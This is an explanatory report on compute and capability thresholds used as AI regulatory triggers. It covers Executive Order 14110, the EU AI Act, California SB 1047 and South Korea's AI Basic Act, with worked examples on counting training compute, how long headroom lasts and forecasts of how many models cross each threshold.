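# Compute and capability thresholds set above current AI systems as regulatory triggers

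## What is a threshold set above current systems, and why would anyone write one?

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the first official rule to impose duties based on how much computation was used to train an AI model. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (Federal Register, 2023). No known model had used that many. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, used about 2 × 10^25, roughly a fifth of the threshold.

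The American thresholds were deliberately set above existing systems. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe them as "designed to capture future models". Several other AI rules are also in force but concern systems that nobody, or almost nobody, has built yet. Some of these thresholds are amounts of computation, while others are dangerous abilities, such as giving workable instructions for obtaining a biological weapon. Depending on the rule, a developer whose model crosses the threshold may have to file a report, run tests, tighten security or stop.

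### Why regulators count computation

To train a model, a computer runs a very large amount of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. The total number of arithmetic steps this takes is the model's training compute. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step on numbers in the format computers use for decimals.

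FLOP is a total number of operations, while FLOP/s is a speed, and the two are easy to confuse. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has travelled. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 operations for models and another for computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days.

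In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated that reaching the 10^26 threshold would cost about $104 million. He assumed Nvidia H100 chips that run at 40 per cent efficiency and rent for $2 an hour. The run would then take about 35 million chip-hours and cost $69 million, and he added half again for bugs and failed runs. A run of 10^25 would cost a tenth as much.

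Regulators count training compute rather than something closer to danger mostly because the figure is available early. A developer has to reserve chips and funding months ahead, so it knows roughly how much compute a model will take before training begins. The company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design or its data. Compute has also tended to rise with capability. Researchers have found that a model's loss, which is the size of its prediction errors, falls predictably as training compute grows. These patterns are known as scaling laws, and lower loss has usually come with better performance on real tasks. This link to capability makes a compute threshold hard to evade. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer might lower a benchmark score without making its model much weaker, but with given methods, cutting compute reduces capability.

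Compute is still a crude measure of risk, as its defenders freely concede. It correlates only loosely with loss, as does loss with capability and capability with risk. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that work done after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model on selected examples, can add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Even a fivefold increase is as large as the gap between GPT-4's training compute and the American threshold.

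### What a threshold can measure

A compute threshold is a stated amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. Anyone with the training plan can tell whether a model will cross it.

A capability threshold specifies a dangerous ability and requires predetermined safeguards once a model has that ability or its developer cannot rule it out. Checking for the ability requires testing an actual model, and the tests may miss it. Capability thresholds are the core of frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which AI companies state which abilities would worry them and what they will do when a model has one.

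A harm threshold is an amount of damage, such as 50 deaths or one billion dollars, below which a rule does not apply. Someone inspecting a model cannot be sure whether it will lead to that much damage, because the damage also depends on who uses the model and how well prepared everyone else is.

Other industries also combine the size of a harm with its probability to set a risk threshold. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use this example to ask what AI regulators could borrow from other industries, and they give each kind of threshold a different role.

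Koessler and colleagues would use compute as an initial filter to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look and some precautions, such as better security, but not to decide whether a developer may go ahead. Capability thresholds would trigger additional safety measures, up to a pause. Risk thresholds would be the ideal basis for such decisions, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. For now, Koessler and colleagues want companies to use risk thresholds to help choose the capability thresholds. A company would first decide how large an increase in, for instance, the chance of a biological attack it could accept. It would then trace the paths from a model's answers to deaths, and set the capability threshold at the level of biological skill where the risk would exceed the accepted amount. When the paper appeared, companies had mostly skipped the first step. They asked whether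 an ability could cause a catastrophe and paid less attention to how likely one was, which may produce thresholds that are too strict.

A model that crosses 10^26 FLOP therefore warrants examination, but the threshold does not establish whether a model is dangerous. People more often forget that this also applies to models below the threshold, which are not necessarily safe.

### Triggers, caps and headroom

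A trigger is a threshold that imposes a duty on developers who cross it but does not forbid crossing it. A cap is a threshold that developers may not cross, or may cross only with permission. The same number can serve as either. Executive Order 14110 used 10^26 as a trigger for reports. Pistillo and colleagues list a 2023 proposal from the Future Society, a think tank, that would have used the same number to prohibit development, and a 2024 draft bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, that would have required developers at that level to get a permit before training. They also list proposals for a moratorium on anything above 10^24, about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute.

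The moratorium proposals differ from the executive order in headroom, the distance between the most advanced existing system and the threshold. A cap at 10^24 has no headroom, so it would have been binding at once, stopping work already under way. A limit with headroom can be in force for months or years without changing what anyone has to do.

Headroom is easiest to state as a multiple of the largest existing training run, but how long it lasts depends on how fast the largest run grows. If the threshold is H times the largest run, and the largest run grows by a factor of g each year, the headroom lasts log H / log g years. For the executive order, H was about 4.8, and training compute for leading models had been growing about fourfold a year, so the headroom came to a little over one year. That was close to what happened. Epoch AI identifies Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, about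 sixteen months after the order, as the first model that it estimates above 10^26. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that by December 2025 a single site had the capacity for more than twenty runs of GPT-4's size every month. The combined compute of those monthly runs is about four times the threshold.

### Reasons to leave room

One reason to set a threshold above existing models, even if the headroom would last only a year or so, is to get early notice of new ones. Heim and Koessler argue that models beyond the frontier (the most capable models at a given date) are the most important to cover, because their abilities may be unprecedented and hard to predict. A compute threshold lets a government learn about such a model while it is still being planned. The executive order called for reports on "ongoing or planned activities" from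 companies that were developing such models or showed an intent to.

A threshold with headroom also places no burden on existing products and spares small developers. Clark thought that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but that many companies, probably including the French developer Mistral, had spent more than $10 million. Lowering a threshold tenfold can therefore extend a rule from a few rich firms to a whole industry. At lower thresholds, the number of models covered rises quickly. Pistillo and colleagues count over 200 models above 10^23 FLOP, up from two in 2017.

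This protection weakens over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, Clark's $104 million run would cost about $10 million after seven years, and an unchanged threshold would cover much smaller companies. Epoch AI extrapolates that around 30 notable models will be above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The executive order partly anticipated this by telling the Secretary of Commerce to update its thresholds regularly.

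Governments also need time to prepare. When Biden signed the order, the United States had no official method for red-teaming a frontier model, which means deliberately attacking it to find out what harm it can do. The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology 270 days to write guidelines, and gave the Department of Energy the same period to plan tools for evaluating nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. Those tools were meant to handle "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems could do. Companies had to start reporting after 90 days, and until the guidelines were ready they would submit the results of any relevant tests they had run themselves. On paper, the nine months of preparation fitted within a year of headroom. Clark commented that governments would have to hire people who could interpret the results.

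The last reason is political, and the evidence for it is weaker. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have strong incentives to judge a risk acceptable once they have spent the money and built the model, and that criteria fixed in advance make this harder. It seems reasonable to infer that lawmakers and companies will also agree more easily on a limit before anyone has a product that exceeds it. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. But in the United States, two measures failed even though they placed little immediate burden on companies. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, with a 10^26 threshold that no known model exceeded, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office in January 2025, weeks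 before Grok-3 came out.

A regulator who leaves headroom is also making a judgment about current models. Heim and Koessler argue that someone who sets the threshold at 10^26 in 2024 should do so because they believe no current model has worrying capabilities, even after fine-tuning and similar improvements. Critics object that a threshold above every existing model permits everything developers are already doing, so lawmakers have written current practice into law and called it a safeguard.

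### The main thresholds

The compute figures below come from Pistillo and colleagues and from Heim and Koessler. The last row, on an order Trump signed in June 2026, comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Instrument | Date | Level | What crossing triggers | Known model above it on adoption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frontier safety frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) | September 2023 to May 2024 | Named dangerous capabilities | Added safeguards, possibly a pause | Some developers reported that their models had no dangerous capabilities |
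| US Executive Order 14110, general models | October 2023; revoked January 2025 | 10^26 operations | Reports on training, security and red-team results | No |
| US Executive Order 14110, models trained mainly on biological sequences | As above | 10^23 operations | The same reports | One estimated above it by July 2024 |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk", with notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | Yes, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
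| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute | Safety duties on the developer (never in force) | No |
| US Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | Cyber capability on a classified benchmark | Voluntary government review of up to 30 days before wider release | Undecided: officials had until August to define the covered models |

American state laws later took up the 10^26 figure too, by which time models had passed it.

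Heim and Koessler recommend that, other things being equal, stricter duties should have higher thresholds, so that the heavy obligations fall on few developers. The first two governments to set thresholds did the opposite. The EU requires more of developers than the American order did, and its compute threshold is a tenth as high.

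## How can a compute threshold create duties before any model has crossed it?

A law can attach a duty to the plan for a training run instead of to the finished model. Under Executive Order 14110, a company whose biggest model was far below 10^26 operations still had to report if it planned to train one above that threshold, or if it owned enough chips in one place to do so. The EU AI Act similarly requires a developer to notify the authorities once it knows that a model will cross the threshold. South Korea's law imposes duties only after the computation has happened.

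The rules also differ on which operations count toward the threshold, whether a developer can argue that it should be exempt, who may change the threshold, and what the penalties are for ignoring it.

### The American order

Biden's executive order relied on the Defense Production Act for the power to demand reports. This 1950 law lets the president prepare American industry to supply the country's defence, and it allows him to obtain information from any person, including for studies of whether industry can do so. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, contrasts the order's broad concerns, which included discrimination and lost jobs, with its reliance on a Cold War law.

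The Department of Commerce therefore justified the reports largely in terms of military supply in its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). Makers of aircraft, tanks and satellites were building AI into their products, so the department argued that the government had to know how many companies could supply advanced models and whether those models were reliable and safe from attack. It also cited dangerous capabilities that foreign adversaries might use. A power to collect information is enough for a trigger, though not for a cap. Anyone who wilfully refused to answer risked a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The fine is tiny compared with the $104 million that Clark estimated for a training run of 10^26 operations, though the prison term might have deterred refusals.

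The 10^26 threshold was meant to be temporary. The order targeted any "dual-use foundation model", meaning a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is good at dangerous tasks or could easily become so. These tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control. The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to replace the threshold with technical conditions based on this description but never did, so it applied for as long as the order was in force. The order also gave companies no way to avoid reporting by showing that their models were harmless.

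For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as those of DNA or proteins, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. On Clark's assumptions, a training run of that size costs about $100,000, which a university laboratory could afford. The threshold was presumably lower because a specialised biological model can be useful, and so dangerous, at a far smaller size than a chatbot.

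The threshold for computing clusters could create a duty even earlier, before a company had decided what to train. Under the order, as published in the Federal Register, anyone who acquired a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The threshold covered only clusters whose chips were in one data centre and connected by links faster than 100 gigabits per second. The duty applied regardless of how the owner used the chips.

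A separate part of the order covered foreign developers who rented American machines. Biden's message to Congress, printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, based this part on an existing national emergency over cyberattacks. The Secretary of Commerce was to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with such attacks. The cloud companies, rather than the developers, would have counted the operations used in training. Until the Secretary defined such a model, the test was a training run above 10^26 operations on a cluster above the threshold of 10^20 operations per second.

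### What companies reported

On 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning relevant models. Three days later, the White House announced that developers of the most powerful systems now had to report their safety test results (Norman-Diamond, 2024, *White House*, Fox News). Companies therefore had to answer questions before any known model had crossed the threshold. Their answers are confidential by law, and the public does not know which companies replied or what they disclosed.

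The survey was a single exercise, and the proposed rule would have made it routine. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) dates the proposal's release to 9 September. It would have worked as follows:

1. Each quarter, on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October, a company would email the department if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 or planned one within six months. A company acquiring a large cluster would do the same.
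2. The department would reply with questions about the training plans, the physical and digital security around them, who held the model's weights (its learned parameters), and the results of red-team tests.
3. The company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one.
4. Once it had no such activity left to report, it would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop writing.

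The rule covered American companies, their foreign branches, and any person or organisation located in the United States. It kept the 10^26 threshold but changed the definition of a cluster, raising the network speed to 300 gigabits per second and no longer requiring the chips to be in one data centre. Biological models would have a separate survey.

Commerce acknowledged that the compute threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the model and cluster thresholds. The range is strange because the department had surveyed the industry seven months before. Either the survey had not settled the question or officials were protecting confidential answers. Commerce put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about eight working weeks each for 15 companies.

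The proposal never took effect. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed it as unfinished in November 2024. Two months later, Trump revoked the order it was based on. The Congressional Research Service warns that Trump's own June 2026 order, under which participation is voluntary, could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

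### The model that crossed while the order was in force

No developer released a model that Epoch AI places above 10^26 FLOP while the order was in force, but xAI very probably trained one. In early January 2025, Elon Musk wrote that xAI had finished Grok-3's pretraining, the long main phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He said that it had taken ten times the compute of Grok-2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-2 took 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put Grok-3 at about 3 × 10^26. Epoch AI's own estimate for Grok-3 is 4.6 × 10^26. Both figures are well above the threshold, and Trump did not revoke the order until 20 January.

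If these estimates are roughly right, xAI planned the run, carried it out and finished the main phase while it had a duty to report. Whether it reported is not public. The rule covered planned training, so the model's release weeks after the repeal does not show that the order expired before it applied to any model.

### The export rule that kept the number

Five days before the repeal, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Framework, another rule that used the 10^26 threshold. These export controls dealt mainly with where American AI chips could go, but they also required a licence to send abroad the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them openly. For exports, the threshold therefore worked more like a cap than a trigger, though developers still needed no permission to train such a model.

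The framework rested on export-control law, so it survived the repeal of Executive Order 14110. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. On 13 May the department announced that it would rescind the framework and would not enforce it in the meantime.

### The European presumption

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no compute threshold, because it regulated uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, rather than the models behind them. Uuk (2026) describes in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* how governments and the European Parliament added rules for general-purpose models, which can serve thousands of different uses, and settled on two tiers in December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright and summarise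 the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" also have heavier duties, which include attacking the model in tests and protecting it from theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that it has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or it becomes known that it will. According to the Act's preamble, this can become known before training ends. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission also expects developers to estimate cumulative training compute before they start a large pretraining run.

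A developer may contest the presumption by submitting evidence with its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. The developer bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission rejects its arguments, the duties apply.

The Commission can also impose these duties on a model below the threshold. Under Article 51, as reproduced by Prighter, a compliance company, it may decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. A developer can ask for reassessment, but not until six months after the decision. A European developer who trains a strong model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore still face these duties. Under the executive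 order, an American developer who stayed just below 10^26 had no duties for the model, though it might still have had to report its cluster.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the maximum fine for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also fine a company for withholding information.

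The Commission began by asking companies for details of their safety and security measures in late August, and by October it was reviewing answers from more than 30 of them, some Chinese, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission did not name the companies, and a request for information does not mean that a company has broken the law. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance, so their current duties depend partly on when a model was released.

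### Will the European number move?

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary law that it drafts itself and that Parliament or the member states' governments can block. Article 51, as worded on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to do this when an update is "necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of what might make one necessary.

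Those examples could justify either raising or lowering the threshold. If better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less compute, the threshold should fall. But as hardware gets cheaper, more companies cross an unchanged threshold with models that are no longer exceptional, which is a reason to raise it. The same sentence could therefore be cited by someone who wants the top tier to contain only the leading models and by someone who wants it to contain every model of a given strength.

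Pressure to change the threshold has grown. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal Commission note that made a review of the threshold one of the year's priorities and gave lower priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. It also reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months.

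The EU amended the AI Act in July. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes later dates for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools. The 10^25 compute threshold appears unchanged, so a company planning a model today should assume it still applies.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It imposes safety duties on developers of AI systems whose cumulative training compute passes 10^26 FLOP, a level set by decree. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

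According to Korean press reports from the time, officials said that no model in Korea or abroad met the test. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, by then almost a year old, used more than four times the compute in the Korean threshold. Both statements can be true, because a model must also meet the decree's conditions on how advanced its technology is and how widely it could affect people's lives, safety and rights. These conditions give the ministry some discretion over whom the law covers and make it hard for outsiders to check the claim that it covers nobody.

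The penalties are light. A company that defies a corrective order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it fines anyone.

### What counts as training compute

Developers do their own counting under all of these rules, and they can do it in two ways. The Commission's guidelines accept both. One starts from the hardware:

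compute = number of chips × seconds of training × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved

Suppose a developer plans to run 20,000 chips for 7.5 million seconds (about 87 days). Clark's assumptions imply that each chip peaks at roughly 2 × 10^15 operations per second, and the chips achieve 40 per cent of that peak. The planned run would therefore use about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

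The other method starts from the model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

A token is a word or part of a word. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: about two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to correct the model. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

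Counting conventions can decide whether a run crosses a threshold. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as one combined step. A developer who counted each combined step once would arrive at 6 × 10^25 for the same run, well below the American threshold. Commerce's proposed rule addressed this in a note that counted each such step as two operations. The guidelines also allow an error of up to 30 per cent in a developer's estimate. For this run, the estimate could therefore fall anywhere from 8.4 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^26, a range that includes 10^26 but is far above 10^25.

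A bigger disagreement is over which computation to count. Pistillo and colleagues point out that there is no agreed standard, and that most published estimates include only the final pretraining run, leaving out test runs and later steps such as fine-tuning. The EU counts all computation intended to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. Commerce's proposed rule counted pretraining and fine-tuning, but it defined training as a process by which a model learns from data, which would seem to exclude producing the data.

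Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, 2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning and 1 × 10^25 for generating synthetic data. The European total includes all three and comes to 1.2 × 10^26. A published estimate might well include only pretraining, which would place the model below the American threshold of 10^26. Under the proposed rule, pretraining and fine-tuning add up to 1.1 × 10^26. But the rule applied to "any AI model training run" above 10^26, so a lawyer could argue that these are separate runs and that neither exceeds the threshold. The executive order had avoided this problem by referring to the compute used to train the model as a whole.

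Thresholds are also harder to apply to companies that adapt someone else's model, because a little fine-tuning should not make them responsible for the whole model. The Commission's guidelines treat a company as the developer of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. California's vetoed SB 1047 would instead have set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning.

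### A planned run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

Suppose the developer of the 20,000-chip run is an American company that also sells in Europe and South Korea. It settles its plans in March and starts training on 1 September. At a steady pace, the run passes 10^25 operations on about 8 September and 10^26 on about 12 November, and ends in late November. The table shows how each regime would apply to these dates if all were in force, including those that governments have withdrawn.

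| Regime | What the developer owes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Information on the planned run and its security; later, on the weights and red-team results | From the planning stage, when Commerce asks |
| Commerce's proposed rule (never final) | A notification, then answers to questions | 15 April, because the run starts within six months; answers 30 days after the questions arrive |
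| AI Diffusion Framework (withdrawn before companies had to comply) | Nothing for training; a licence to export unpublished weights | Before the weights leave the country |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Notification, then the duties for systemic risk | Within two weeks of knowing that the run will pass 10^25, so normally before 1 September |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force) | Risk management and a report to the ministry, if the decree's other conditions are met | After about 12 November |
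| US federal rules today | Nothing because of compute; voluntary review if the model's cyber abilities qualify | Before wider release |

The American and European notices both arrive before training starts. A developer that failed to foresee crossing the European threshold would still have to notify the Commission by about 22 September, two weeks after the crossing and more than two months before the model was finished. It would also struggle to persuade the Commission that its model was an exception, because the total training compute would be twelve times the threshold.

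The cluster threshold would not cover this project. At peak speed the 20,000 chips perform about 4 × 10^19 operations per second, less than half the 10^20 that required a report, but they can complete the run in three months. With 50,000 of the same chips, the company would have reached the cluster threshold and finished in about five weeks. If the order had covered only clusters, a developer could have trained a model above 10^26 operations without reporting it, by using a smaller cluster for longer.

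## When do models cross a compute threshold, and why do some powerful ones stay below it?

### How long headroom lasts

The headroom formula can also be written with the threshold T and the largest training run so far, C, where g is again the yearly growth factor of the largest run:

t = ln(T/C) / ln(g)

If training compute grows fivefold a year, it takes one year to go from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP to the American threshold of 10^26. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so at that rate a model would have crossed the threshold around March 2024. Grok-3, which did cross it, came out in February 2025, eleven months after that date.

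The predicted growth rate was about right. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, is 23 times GPT-4's compute, and a 23-fold increase in 23 months is slightly more than fivefold a year. The predicted date was off by eleven months, a serious error when the predicted headroom was twelve months, because the compute used in the largest training run grows in jumps. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) lists Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, as the largest model of 2023 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as the largest of 2024. Gemini Ultra's record therefore stood for more than a year, until Grok-3 raised it ninefold.

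Because the formula uses logarithms, making a threshold ten times higher delays the crossing by only 1.4 years if compute grows fivefold a year. A twofold error in the estimate of the current largest run, which is easy to make when developers keep their totals secret, moves the predicted date by about five months.

Slower growth in training compute would make more difference. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training runs can grow faster than this supply while developers devote a rising share of their chips to a single run or train for longer, but not indefinitely. If growth in the largest run slowed to the same rate, a fivefold gap would last 21 months.

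### How many models are above each threshold

After the first crossing, a regulator needs to know how many more to expect. Kumar and Manning made a forecast in April 2025 by starting from the world's total AI computation and dividing it among individual models:

1. They projected how fast the total would grow. Past training runs suggested 6.3-fold a year, while a separate forecast of chip supply and use suggested 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which comes to about 4.1-fold.
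2. They assigned 40 per cent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments and to running models for users.
3. They assumed that the largest run of each year would usually take between 5 and 50 per cent of all training compute. GPT-3 had taken 46 per cent in 2020.
4. They divided training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 per cent went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.
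5. They drew models at random until each size class had used up its share, then counted those above each threshold. They ran this simulation 1,000 times.

The table gives the median forecast for the total number of models released by each date, with the 90 per cent interval in brackets.

| Threshold | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
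| 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

More models cross the threshold each year than the year before, although the percentage growth in the total slows. The number of models above 10^25 nearly doubles in 2025 and grows by about 40 per cent in 2028.

As a check, Kumar and Manning ran the simulation for 2020 to 2023 and found that their intervals contained every historical count. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than it sounds because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the years they tested.

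Later counts are a fairer test. By mid-April 2025, Epoch AI had found 30 public models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Six of the 30 had been released in the previous two months, a rate of 36 a year. The median forecast for 2025 was 22 new models and the upper end of the interval was 37, so releases were running near the top of the range. For 10^26, Epoch AI's own extrapolation of around 30 notable models by the start of 2027 is close to the 24 in the table, but both projections draw on Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is only weak support for either.

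Counts of models above 10^25 FLOP are probably too low. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reported around 20, based on an Epoch AI list consulted on 30 December 2024. A few months later, Kumar and Manning cited an Epoch AI count of 24 for the end of 2024. The counts may differ partly because Epoch AI's database runs a few months behind releases. The database also includes only notable models, such as highly cited or widely used ones.

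The forecast's counts could be higher or lower than a regulator's actual caseload. Some Chinese models above 10^25 FLOP are never sold in Europe, so the EU has no authority over them. But companies that modify someone else's model may acquire duties of their own, and the forecast doesn't include these companies.

### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A regulator who wants a steadier caseload could set the threshold relative to the largest existing model. In Kumar and Manning's example, the regulator records the size of the largest model at the start of each three-month period, and extra duties apply to any model trained in that period that is at least a tenth of that size. They forecast a median of 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend, though the 90 per cent intervals run from 6 to 35.

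The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest stays steady only if the largest model keeps getting bigger. In 2024 the largest model was no bigger than the year before, and the same simulation puts 31 models within that range.

A sudden jump in the frontier has the opposite effect. Under such a rule, the lower limit would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP at the start of 2025, a tenth of Gemini Ultra's compute, and would have risen to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP after Grok-3 came out. A new model with GPT-4o's compute would have had extra duties in January but none in April.

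Kumar and Manning note that whether that is acceptable depends on whether a model's risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from its position relative to the frontier. Instructions for making a biological weapon do not become less useful because another company has trained a larger model. A frontier-relative threshold suits the worry that the largest models will have abilities nobody has seen before. It has no headroom above current systems, because whoever trains the largest model is always covered. The regulator must also know how large that model is, which its developer may not want to reveal.

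### Falling compute for the same performance

As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold also corresponds to a higher level of performance. Algorithmic efficiency is the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for the same performance. If that compute falls by a factor of e each year, performance that once took C₀ operations takes C₀ / e^t after t years. If it falls threefold each year, performance that took 10^26 operations in 2023 takes 10^26 / 27, or about 4 × 10^24, in 2026, which is less than half the European threshold.

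The same calculation works in reverse. A developer who uses 9 × 10^25 operations in 2026 gets performance that would have required 2.4 × 10^27 in 2023. This second figure is the model's effective compute. The model is just below the American threshold, but matching it with 2023 methods would have taken 24 times the threshold.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a fixed level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, which is close to a threefold reduction each year. Its range ran from five to fourteen months, or between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year. After three years at those rates, matching the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations would take between 7 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^25. Only rates near the slow end of the range would keep that figure above the European threshold of 10^25.

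The highest estimate comes from a LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which suggests that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixtyfold a year. The post defends its method against the objection that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok-3, produce most of the result. Without Grok-3, the compute needed for one band of capability still falls by 3.5 orders of magnitude a year, or about 3,000-fold. But the two figures are very far apart, and the discussion of the post acknowledges that the results span a wide interval and seem sensitive to choices that should hardly matter.

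It is also doubtful that such a rate could last. If the compute needed to train a given model fell sixtyfold each year, a run of 10^26 operations would shrink to about 5 × 10^20 after three years. On Clark's assumptions, a single H100 chip could do that in a week. Nobody is close to training a model of that quality on one chip. A very high rate may hold briefly while other developers catch up with a new ability, partly by learning from the leader's outputs, but it is a poor basis for a threshold meant to last several years.

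Data that OpenAI published in November 2026 provide more evidence about the rate but don't establish it. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports how well the company's models predict held-out text after pretraining alone. The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to each correct next token, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models below 0.8.

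Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Either better methods or much larger training runs could produce such a change. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI mainly credits long-term investment in research and compute, which covers both. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see these scores plotted against training FLOP, which would show how much of the gain came from efficiency.

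### Frontier models below 10^26

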